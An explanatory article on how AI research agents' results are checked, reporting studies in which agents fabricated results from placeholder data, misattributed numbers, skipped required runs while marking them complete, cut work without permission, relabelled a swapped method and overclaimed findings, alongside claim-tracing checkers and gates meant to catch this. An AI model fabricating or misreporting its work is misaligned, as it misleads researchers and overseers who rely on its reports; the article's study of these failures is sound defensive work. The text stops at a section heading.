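# Verification and reproducibility safeguards in AI agents that run scientific research

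## What research agents do and what it means to check their work

A research agent is a system that chooses and carries out research steps itself. It is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then write text and computer code. The agent may write code, run experiments and draft the paper. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from tools by who picks the next action. A model is a tool if a person types each request and decides what follows, but the system counts as an agent if it makes those decisions, even within a single stage such as data analysis. Some agents handle only one stage, and others go from an idea to a finished manuscript with little more than the topic supplied by a person.

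Automated research is older than language models. About two decades ago, the Robot Scientist programme repeatedly formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to test them and interpreted the results. Ding and colleagues recount that it logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form, so anyone could audit a claim. Agents built on language models can investigate far more kinds of question, but they are not guaranteed to keep such a record or to write a paper that agrees with it.

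### From a question to a paper

Take a concrete task: does a certain drug lower blood pressure? A hospital group lets researchers use an existing dataset of 20,000 patients, with their prescriptions, blood pressure readings, ages, weights and diagnoses. Someone gives the agent the data and the question. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The agent first has to sharpen the question, since "lower" could mean systolic or diastolic pressure, after one month or after six. It writes down a short hypothesis, then searches the literature and records a list of papers and some notes. From these it might learn that earlier trials found drops of around 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit). Next, it plans which patients to include, which reading to use as the outcome, and which other differences between patients to adjust for. The plan may be only a paragraph in the agent's working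 notes, and the agent can rewrite it at any time unless something stops it.

Then it writes and runs code, usually several scripts, to clean the data, fit a statistical model and draw the figures. Some attempts crash or give odd output, so the agent edits the code and tries again. Each attempt leaves result files and printed output. In the analysis stage, the agent reads the results, decides which ones answer the question, and may go back to fit another model. Finally, it writes a paper, reporting in the abstract that the drug lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg.

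A *run* is one complete execution of this process, including everything the agent did and produced. Its *artifacts* are the files it leaves behind, including code, data, result files, figures and the paper. The *log* is the time-ordered record of what the agent did and what its programs printed. *Provenance* is the recorded path from a reported claim, here the 6 mmHg, back to the run, code and data that produced it. Most readers get only the paper, which the agent wrote last and which leaves out nearly all of this material.

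### Three questions about a finished paper

One check is whether the work happened as described. *Fabrication* is reporting a number or experiment that no run produced. An example would be the paper reporting that the effect held after excluding patients with kidney disease when no script excluded them. *Misattribution* is reporting a real number from the agent's files as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. This would be the case if the 6 mmHg were in the result files, but for diastolic pressure. A reader can settle both cases with a complete log and very little knowledge of medicine.

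Scientists long used "reproduction" and "replication" loosely, but the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defined them separately. *Reproduction* means getting the same result again from the same data and the same or equivalent code. *Replication* means testing the same claim again with new data or a newly built study. A third property, *robustness*, means that the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data.

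Checking validity means checking whether the work supports the conclusion, which it may not do even if the result passes every test of repetition.

The drug study can go wrong in each of these ways separately. Suppose the hospital database stores a missing follow-up reading as 0, and the agent's script treats the zeros as real. If patients on the drug missed more visits than the others, the zeros lower their average more and the drug looks more effective. Anyone who reruns the script on the same file gets the same 6 mmHg. The National Academies' committee noted that rerunning code with an undetected error may produce the same wrong answer. A replication at a second hospital that leaves missing readings blank would probably expose the problem.

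Even with the zeros fixed, the drop might be 4 mmHg if the agent takes each patient's last reading, but only 1 mmHg, too small to tell from noise, if it averages the whole year. Both choices are defensible. The published 4 mmHg would reproduce perfectly, but it would not be robust because it depends on which choice the agent made. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work on real drugs in which estimates for the same drug and outcome changed direction or significance across study designs and databases.

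The most troublesome findings are reproducible, replicable and robust but still don't support the conclusion drawn from them. For example, doctors tend to prescribe blood pressure drugs after a high reading, and an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one whether or not the patient takes anything. A study that only compares patients before and after the prescription will find a drop at this hospital and at the next one, under almost any way of averaging the readings, but the drop is not evidence that the drug works. Showing that it works would require a different design, with a proper comparison group.

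A failed replication is also ambiguous. A sound study of a small effect can fail to replicate because the second study, at another hospital, had only 300 patients, too few to detect the effect reliably. The National Academies' committee accepts that rigorous, well-reported work may not replicate. It also warns against counting a replication as successful only when both studies reach statistical significance, the conventional threshold for calling a result unlikely to be chance.

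*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents to test whether ten studies from a leading management journal could be reproduced and whether their findings were robust to other valid analysis choices. One agent listed the points at which the original analyst could have chosen differently. Another removed the options it judged statistically invalid, before anyone had seen an estimate. A third ran every remaining combination, and a fourth checked the third one's code. All ten papers reproduced, but the share of valid analyses that kept both the published direction and statistical significance ranged from zero, in two of the papers, to 78%. The direction usually stayed the same, but the result was often no longer significant.

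Those shares depend on which analyses count as valid, and an AI agent decided that. In three of the papers, it rated the original authors' headline analysis invalid, and some of those authors would no doubt disagree. Still, a reader who knew only that all ten papers had reproduced could not have identified the fragile ones.

### Counting what a checker catches

Tests of checkers, whether people or models, use a few standard measures. Suppose a checker examines 100 claims from agents' papers, and the testers already know that 20 of them are wrong.

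| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Checker passes it | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of real errors that the checker finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of its findings that are correct, here 15 of 23, or about 65%. The other eight findings are *false positives*, correct claims that the checker flagged as errors, and they make up 10% of all the correct claims. Neither recall nor precision means much alone. For example, a checker that flags every claim has perfect recall.

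Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same checker reads 1,000 claims, 20 of which are wrong, it still catches 15 errors but also flags 98 of the 980 correct claims, so precision drops to about 13%. A checker that looks good on a test set full of errors may therefore produce mostly false alarms on ordinary papers. Recall is difficult to measure because someone has to know how many errors there were to find.

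### Why agents change the problem

Human researchers also write buggy code and choose among analyses. In a well-known experiment that Bertran and colleagues describe, 29 teams received the same data on football referees and were asked whether darker-skinned players get more red cards. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Agents can run this kind of study in far less time and for less money. A similar study in finance took 343 researchers and roughly 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao repeated its design with 150 agents, which tested six hypotheses on one set of stock market data in about 25 hours for $1,558, or around $10 per agent.

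At that price, someone who wants a particular answer can buy 150 analyses and publish only the one they like. *Selective analysis* means choosing which analysis to report after seeing which results look favourable. It can happen without bad faith. An agent that keeps adjusting its model until the output looks sensible may be doing it within a single run. Bertran and colleagues conclude more generally that when defensible analyses cost almost nothing, evidence becomes plentiful and easy to select from.

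Agents' output also varies when nobody is steering them. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, each ran 20 times on a social science question with an identical prompt, producing many estimates per run. Fifteen recorded decisions, such as which estimator to use, explained 22% of the variation among estimates within a Codex run and 1% within a Claude Code run. Most of the variation in Claude Code's individual estimates came from random seeds, quirks of data preparation and implementation details, although its decisions did predict a run's overall conclusion well. Reproducing Claude Code's estimates would therefore require the code itself, not just a methods section that listed all fifteen decisions.

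Repeating an agent's work can mean rerunning its saved scripts, which should give the same number, or starting the agent again from the same prompt. The second is closer to hiring another analyst, who will write different scripts and may reach a different answer. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for automated laboratories, describes a tension between these agents' probabilistic behavior and the determinism that reproducible science assumes.

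Reading an agent's report carefully is a weak check on its work. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents that received the same data and question but different personas. They often reported opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. Yet 86% of the reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% passed with a majority of independent human experts. Even careful experts could miss the problem if each analysis is defensible on its own, because the problem is then how the agent chose the analysis, which the final report does not show.

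There are also too many papers for the people able to read them. arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. Boboris (2026) reports these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and names AI tools as one of the causes. On 1 October arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Because the limit applies only to the submitter and not to every author, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These counts do not show how many of the papers came from agents, or how many are bad.

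Conferences and journals are affected too. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the previous year. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people, but that is still only about one member per paper, and early-career researchers do much of the field's reviewing, unpaid. Some journals cannot recruit reviewers fast enough. Turner (2026) reproduces a letter in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* in which a journal turned down a manuscript without review because it had run out of reviewing capacity.

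### What a reader can inspect today

Ding and colleagues looked at what developers of research agents release for others to check. They screened 125 candidate papers, found 24 runnable systems to analyze in detail, and read the full text for each, including any appendices and released code. Developers released code for 20 of the 24 systems (83%), but random seeds or execution traces for only nine (38%). A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and without it a rerun can give a different result. A trace is a log in the sense used above. Developers reported checking whether the system's ideas were new for nine systems (38%), but Ding and colleagues found no independent evidence that any of these checks works. In the blood pressure study, a reader could typically get the agent's software but not find out what the agent did in the run that produced the 6 mmHg result.

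These percentages are rough. One person did the coding, and a second coder who checked ten of the systems agreed on 90% of the labels for released artifacts, but on only 60% for novelty checks, 60% for whether the developers disclosed how they selected results, and 50% for how autonomous a system is. Ding and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the more interpretive rates as showing only a direction. Even the 90% is hard to interpret, because the second coder worked from abstracts, which rarely mention released code, according to the survey. Nobody tried to run the repositories, so 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems with working code. A few miscoded entries would not erase the gap between 20 systems and nine, but the novelty figure is less reliable.

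### The safeguards

Researchers have proposed and tested several kinds of check on this work:

- Claim tracing links each number in a paper to the run, code and data behind it, so that fabrication and misattribution become visible.
- Repeating the work can mean rerunning the saved code, rebuilding the study from its description, or, where the field allows it, putting the claim to a proof checker or a laboratory test.
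- An *AI reviewer* is a language model that looks for errors in research or judges whether it meets stated criteria, either from the paper alone (*text-only review*) or by also opening and running the code on the deposited data (*execution-based review*).
- *Cross-model review* gives the checking to a different model from the one that did the work, usually from another developer, in the hope that the two make different mistakes.
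- Correction for selective analysis replays the agent's choices to estimate how far picking among results has inflated the one it reported.
- A *frozen analysis plan*, a machine-readable form of preregistration, fixes the hypothesis, data, tests and pass criteria before anyone sees a result, and a *gate*, a fixed check that a claim must pass before the workflow may go on or report it, can enforce the plan.
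- Human review puts a qualified person in front of the plan, the log or the paper, with the authority to reject it.

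## How research agents produce wrong or uncheckable results

Research agents were already writing complete machine learning papers in 2025, but many of the results in them were not real. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks from workshops at three large machine learning conferences. They had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, do the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment. The figure of about 80% fabricated or invalid results comes from this test. It is rough because the test covered only one agent and ten tasks, and an AI judge with access to the code flagged the cases. According to the logs, when a program crashed or a software package was missing, the agent often generated plausible numbers and carried on, even under explicit instructions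 not to fabricate results.

Newer agents usually get their code to run, and their failures have become harder to spot.

### Fifteen problems without a published answer

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. Nobody had published these follow-ups, so an agent could not look up the answers. The testers had no reference answers to grade against either, so each scientist stated in advance what a worthwhile follow-up would need to contain. One wanted a new way of describing an atom's surroundings in simulations of metals that would match the old method's accuracy with at most half the training data. An AI agent drafted the task descriptions and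 grading criteria from these statements, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems and produced 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The agents worked under generous conditions, with the original paper's code and data, internet access, no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work. For six problems they also had a server with eight high-end graphics processors. The task description stated every criterion the grader would apply.

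Lee and colleagues checked submissions using two rubrics (lists of specific questions). The first covers *integrity*, meaning whether a submission is trustworthy regardless of what it found, for instance whether its numbers trace back to the logs. The second, which differs for each research direction, covers *completeness*, meaning whether the required files and records are there, and *sufficiency*, meaning whether the work meets the scientist's standard.

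None of the 135 submissions passed on all three criteria: integrity, completeness and sufficiency. On integrity, 114 failed, and only three agents had any passes. Only one submission, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none was sufficient.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
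| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The headline results are strict because a paper fails if it fails any one integrity item. If a paper has to pass only 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra passes on 13 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 pass on nine each. The other six agents still pass on none, so the strict rule does not explain their failures.

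The grader was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the top-scoring agent. It graded each submission four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the gradings passed it. To validate the grader, Lee and colleagues asked the original papers' authors to criticize three anonymized agent papers each. The grader matched all 41 of these experts' judgments on whether a paper had met its research goal. The experts also named 133 major weaknesses. The rubrics covered 94% of these, and the grader matched the expert's judgment on 83% of the ones covered. For criticisms about overall quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%.

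This validation approximates the grader's recall but does not measure its precision. The experts did not answer a separate question about integrity, and none of the papers they read came from GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison cannot show whether the model favored its own work. In a separate check, the grader assessed 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them. The count of 114 could therefore shift, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap between one agent passing 98% of integrity items and another passing 54%.

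### From the first comparison to the abstract

An agent's experiment can go wrong as early as the choice of what to compare its method with. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take four machine learning ideas from concept to finished paper, using a chain of six agents and as little human help as possible. Three attempts failed. One involved a planning method meant to avoid disasters in unpredictable environments. The agents tested it on FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling through, against a *baseline*, the existing method it had to beat. Both methods had a disaster rate of zero, so the experiment could not have favored either. The agents also ran it with only one random seed.

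Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether research agents are biased in choosing datasets. They gave two open-source agents a list of 20 invented datasets with meaningless names, along with the best previous score on each, and told them to pick four. The agents tended to pick either the datasets with high previous scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list. They did not favor datasets on which their own methods did well, so the bias looks more like carelessness than cheating. Even so, a paper that tests only on easy data is misleading.

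Another risk is leakage, when information from the test data gets into the development of the method. Luo and colleagues tested for this by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method developed without access to those labels should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, and a higher score would suggest that the agent had seen them. Neither agent looked at the test data during training. But both used test scores to decide which experiments to report, favoring those that did well on the test data even if their training or validation results were weak. This is a form of selective analysis, and rerunning the reported experiment would not expose it. In *Into the Unknown*, the grader found that agents had used held-out data during development in 23 of the 135 submissions.

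Agents also shrink the task when part of it is slow or computationally demanding. One *Into the Unknown* problem required a quantum simulation method to run on four benchmarks under two hardware layouts, for a total of eight runs. Claude Opus 4.8 skipped the two most demanding runs on one layout, arguing that the results had to match those of a simpler method, and filled in that method's numbers. The argument may well be right, and the agent recorded it in its notes. But its final check covered only the other layout and still marked all four benchmarks as passed on both. Luo and colleagues found that the two agents they studied sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or made up a new dataset, without mentioning it in the resulting paper.

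Agents also sometimes report experiments that never ran. In one *MLR-Bench* case, the coding agent could not get its experiment to work and simulated the results instead. The resulting paper reported R² scores (a measure of how well a model fits the data) that a human reviewer thought unrealistically high, and the AI judge found the problem by reading the code. In *Into the Unknown*, 68 submissions claimed work that the agent had not completed, and 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Some of those numbers are probably fabricated and others misattributed, and the two problems call for different checks.

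Only two of the 135 submissions presented hard-coded numbers, typed directly into the program, as computed results. Agents may therefore be inventing data less often than in 2025, although the two studies used different tasks and definitions. Some false claims about completed work matter much less than others. In one run, the agent recorded that it had run every method ten times with different seeds, but it had run one baseline only once. That baseline has no random element, so the nine missing runs would not have changed the result.

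The most common integrity failure, in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. The attempt that Trehan and Chopra tested on FrozenLake shows how such a mismatch develops. The core idea was to plan by *tree search*, which explores many possible sequences of moves, and to train the search together with a model of the environment. Training was so slow that after an hour the program had finished less than 1% of the steps, and it kept hitting the cloud service's time limits. The coding agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the tree search with a standard technique called actor-critic, which it said preserved the core idea. The method was still called "Stochastic-DTS", where DTS stands for differentiable tree search. A separate agent that evaluated the experiment noticed the change and called the name a misnomer. Without that check, readers could have credited tree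 search with results that came from actor-critic.

An agent can also mistake a fault in its own setup for a finding. In another of the failed attempts, the coding agent had to rewrite Dreamer, a well-known learning system, as the baseline. The new version passed along zeros instead of the real rewards, so the part that learns from rewards had nothing to learn from. The baseline performed 95% below its published level, and the agents went ahead with the comparison anyway. Any result would have reflected the bug, because a new method can easily beat a broken baseline. The evaluating agent caught this problem too. A bug in a new method's own code can also make a good idea look worthless.

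Agents usually overclaim at the last stage, when they write up the work. Claude Code's drafts for Trehan and Chopra described the work as "the first ever paper" in its area or claimed "seminal contributions", regardless of the results. The researchers traced part of the problem to the agents judging experiments from summary reports written during execution rather than from the raw logs, so an optimistic summary shaped everything written after it. Their one successful attempt, on detecting prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, passed a code audit by the organizers of Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, and was accepted there. But people had to point out degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results, and tone down the draft.

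Agents also overclaim from negative results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-made datasets. The agents then presented these failures as substantive findings, although the tests were too weak to support them.

### Why agents miss their own mistakes

Most of these errors could be found in the agent's own files. To see why agents missed them, Lee and colleagues read the full logs of 64 submissions. In 58, they saw lenient self-checking, in which an agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it cut the required work without permission. The audited cases include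 none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three strongest agents, so these rates are probably worse than those of the best current agents. All six submissions without lenient self-checking came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the other agent in the top three.

A check can appear thorough and still miss skipped experiments. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had run, using the list in the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews. More reviews would not have caught the omission unless one of them compared the runs with the original plan.

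Failing to backtrack is less clearly a fault. On the metals problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the old one on one split of the data but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. The method also missed the efficiency target and did worse on all three additional metals. After substantial attempts to improve it, the agent wrote a paper about these results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped pursuing the task's objective. That is fair for a benchmark, but for readers of the paper, an honest account of a failed method is much less of a problem than a false claim that it worked.

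Kirgis and colleagues saw similar behavior in a different kind of test. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both agent-written papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the usage budget unspent. They asked for criticism, as instructed, but over dozens of rounds the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems the human graders later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

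Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model and different agent software, nearly all the same failures recurred. An agent can apparently have an accurate list of its paper's weaknesses and still not do the work needed to fix them.

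In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how agents reasoned in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown chemicals. They labelled each step in an agent's log, using categories such as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence, and testing or revising a belief, and mapped how the steps depended on each other. In 68% of logs, the agent obtained a result but didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

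I would not read these percentages as error rates, because the label "evidence ignored" was most common in routine tasks with a known procedure (82%) and less common in tasks where the agent had to work out something hidden (60%). An unused result may do little harm when the next step is the same either way.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also did the labelling. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS, and all three are well behind today's best models.

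These failures may come more from the underlying model than from the *scaffold*, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. On the harder tasks, giving an agent the opening steps of an earlier successful run did not help, and it needed almost the whole solution. *Into the Unknown* supports this finding. Its four Claude models all ran in the same software, yet Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of integrity items and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%. Better models do seem to make research agents more honest, but the agents cannot yet be left to check their own work.

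### What a reader could find out

A reader who knows the field can spot some of these failures in the paper itself, such as both methods scoring zero on FrozenLake, an experiment that used one seed, or an abstract that overstates the results. Such a reader can also notice implausible numbers. One of the human reviewers for *MLR-Bench* noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. But the same reviewer would not catch a fabricated number that looked reasonable.

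Other failures show up only in the code or logs. These include simulated data, skipped runs, a method swapped for a simpler one, zeros in place of rewards, and the use of test scores to choose what to report. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether agents' work contained such flaws. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Most of the developers that Ding and colleagues surveyed release no execution traces, so most readers cannot make the fuller check.

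Some failures cannot be detected even from a complete log of the run. Someone can run an agent 20 times and release only the full, accurate log of the best attempt. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about peer review, where a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. A log also has no entry for a comparison that the agent never considered. The four missing runs in the "41/41" case were found only because the agent had written them into its plan. Finally, the data may be wrong before the agent receives them, like the zeros in the blood pressure example, in which case the log will show a correct calculation on wrong numbers.

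## Tracing each claim to the record that produced it

A patient reader could find many of the errors described so far by checking the agent's files, but a single run may produce thousands of result entries. Claim tracing automates part of that search.

In the blood pressure study, a tracking program would give each run of the agent's analysis script an identifier and store the code version, data file, settings, printed output and results. When the agent writes that the drug lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg, it attaches the identifier or the exact line of the log. A checker then looks up the record. It may confirm only that the run exists and finished, or it may also search the saved results for a 6 or test whether that 6 is the drop in systolic rather than diastolic pressure. If the check fails, the workflow can delete the claim, send it back to the agent for repair or pass it to a person.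 None of this helps if the agent can edit the record, because it could then make the record agree with the paper.

### Gates before and after the code runs

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with one gate before each experiment and another after it. The system starts from an *evidence contract*, a short file listing what must exist before the agent may report success. For a model-training task, the contract might require three files (the model, its metrics and a training log), a validation loss between 0 and 5, and a final execution status of "FINISHED".

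Before any code runs, the approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields, metrics without a type and range, or placeholders such as "TBD". Three AI agents must then approve the contract, each with a confidence of at least 0.7. After the code has run, the verification gate queries MLflow, an open-source program for recording machine learning experiments. It checks that the identifier exists, that the execution finished, that every file specified in the contract is there and, if the contract requires it, that the metrics fall within their ranges.

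The agent's response to a failure depends on the cause. If files are missing, it tries to log them again, and if the program crashed, it repairs and reruns it. The agent gets at most two attempts at each kind of repair before the task goes to a person. If a metric is out of range, the agent goes back and revises the contract. This is questionable because it lets the agent change the pass mark after seeing the result, which a frozen analysis plan is meant to prevent.

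Chen ran eight tasks through three versions of the system, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without gates, the agents reported success on all eight, and Chen found supporting evidence for none of them. With only the verification gate, Chen counted two false completions. With both gates, there were none. Seven tasks passed, and the approval gate blocked the eighth because its contract contained placeholders. The full system took about 8% longer than the version without gates.

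The comparison is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The version without gates did not have to log anything to MLflow, so a missing record does not show that the agent skipped the work. In the version with one gate, the gate caught both failures, returning a failed verdict each time according to Chen's own case studies. Chen defines a false completion as a task marked as verified without valid evidence, so the count for one gate should be zero. The approval gate demonstrably stopped two bad contracts before the agent wasted time running them, but it also blocked a task that had passed in the version with one gate.

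One of the two bad contracts required eight metrics, but the training code logged only five. The approval gate rejected it, and the agent reduced the contract to five metrics. That is sensible if the other three were unnecessary, but an agent could drop any evidence it cannot supply in the same way.

Chen designed all eight tasks and ran each system on them once. Chen argues that one run is enough because an identifier either exists or does not, but an agent may save its files on one attempt and not on the next. The paper is also inconsistent. It lists five verified tasks for the version with one gate in one table and six in another, and it describes the same task as training an image classifier in one place and recovering from an import error in another.

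Most of the task checks confirm only that files exist, such as a chart, a summary or a data file with three named fields, so an agent could pass them with made-up numbers. The gate also doesn't check the report. In one of Chen's motivating examples, a report gives an accuracy of 94.3% when the metrics file records 76.2%. As Chen specifies it, the gate tests whether the logged 76.2% is within the contract's range, so it would not detect the mismatch.

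### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined individual numbers in agents' papers, using the files released with *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which 114 of 135 submissions failed on integrity. Two team members labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, using each number's context and the three closest matches in the agent's result files. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 could be traced to the result that the agent's paper described, 47 appeared in the files only as something other than what the paper described, and six did not appear at all.

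Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were somewhere in the agent's own files. After adjusting for how they had sampled the claims, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at 81%. In one paper, the agent attributed the baseline's score of 0.9992 to its new method. In others, it reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single seed's result as the average over three.

This makes the obvious automatic test nearly useless. Searching an agent's files for the reported value accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

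Chance matches also make the four-in-five figure harder to interpret. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested for them by shifting real numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, which made the numbers wrong, and 88% of the shifted values still matched something in the files. An invented number would often match something too, so the annotators could have labelled it as coming from the wrong source. In one of their examples, a reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could be a coincidence. The 81% is therefore the share of unsupported numbers that had a match somewhere, and the share that agents copied from the wrong place may be lower. The six missing numbers are ambiguous as well, because an agent may have calculated them without saving them or quoted them from earlier literature.

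The labels look fairly reliable, since the two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 claims they both labelled. But when the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims blind, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source".

### Matching the description as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker is an ordinary program with no language model. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper's source, along with the nearby words or, for a number in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then searches only the result files that the agent's programs wrote, not the paper, the code or the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

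For every matching value, the checker compares the words around the claim with the words in the file's path and labels:

score = shared words ÷ (√distinct words in either × √distinct words around the claim)

Suppose a paper reports that a wide network reached a test accuracy of 0.8312, and there are 16 distinct content words around the number. The same figure occurs in two result files. (This example is invented.)

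| Where 0.8312 occurs | Shared words | Distinct words in either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| results/wide_network/test_metrics.json, "final accuracy" | 4 | 20 | 0.22 |
| sweeps/lr_03.json, "best accuracy" | 1 | 21 | 0.05 |

The checker keeps the best score, 0.22, which is above its threshold of 0.12. It then repeats the search with ten *decoys*, nearby values such as 0.8310 and 0.8314, and certifies the claim only if the real number scores higher than all ten. The decoys guard against false matches in files that hold hundreds of similar accuracies under similar labels, where almost any number would have a well-matched entry.

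If the wide network's real test accuracy were 0.8047 but the agent had copied 0.8312 from the sweep, a value search would still accept the claim. The checker would reject it because the best available score is 0.05.

The checker would probably miss a subtler mix-up, because word overlap is a crude guide to meaning and the threshold is low. If the agent had copied 0.8312 from the wide network's validation results, the label would share the words "wide", "network" and "accuracy" with the claim. That would give a score of 0.16, which is enough for the checker to certify the number unless a decoy matched equally well.

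The annotators judged 78 of the 85 claims the checker certified (92%) to be traceable, including 27 of 29 from submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were final. The context score raised the share of correct certifications from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not improve that share further, but they cut the rate at which the checker certified deliberately wrong values from 18.9% to 1.3%, which matters most if an agent is inventing numbers.

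The drawback is that the checker certifies only about 23% of claims. An estimated 57% of the uncertified claims in the set-aside submissions were traceable, as were 72% of those in the submissions used for development. Often the right entry narrowly missed the threshold because the sentence reported several numbers, or a log line with a generic label scored higher. Treating uncertified claims as false would therefore be wrong more often than right.

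Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide and the same three matches for each number, and asked it for a label. They compared the two methods on 129 claims not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

| Method | Claims accepted | Of these, traceable | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value search | 127 | 94 | 74% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 89% |
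| Checker and language model agree | 52 | 51 | 98% |

Across all 211 claims, the language model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones and the checker accepted seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as the model's main weakness, but the model also accepted far more supported claims. On the 129 claims above, an acceptance from either method was equally likely to be right. The checker's clearer advantages are that it gives the same answer every time, needs almost no resources to rerun and shows which entry it relied on. Using both seems better than using either alone, although the model still depends on the checker to find candidate entries.

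The checker also ran on 99 of the 135 submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5's result is unusual because only 14% of its numbers were certified, although it passed about 90% of its integrity items in the benchmark. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because the benchmark's grader had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers and so mostly examined headline results, but they did not label enough of that agent's numbers to test this. The 36 missing submissions include the largest ones, and the sample has only four of GPT-6 Astra's 15.

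### Changing the judge

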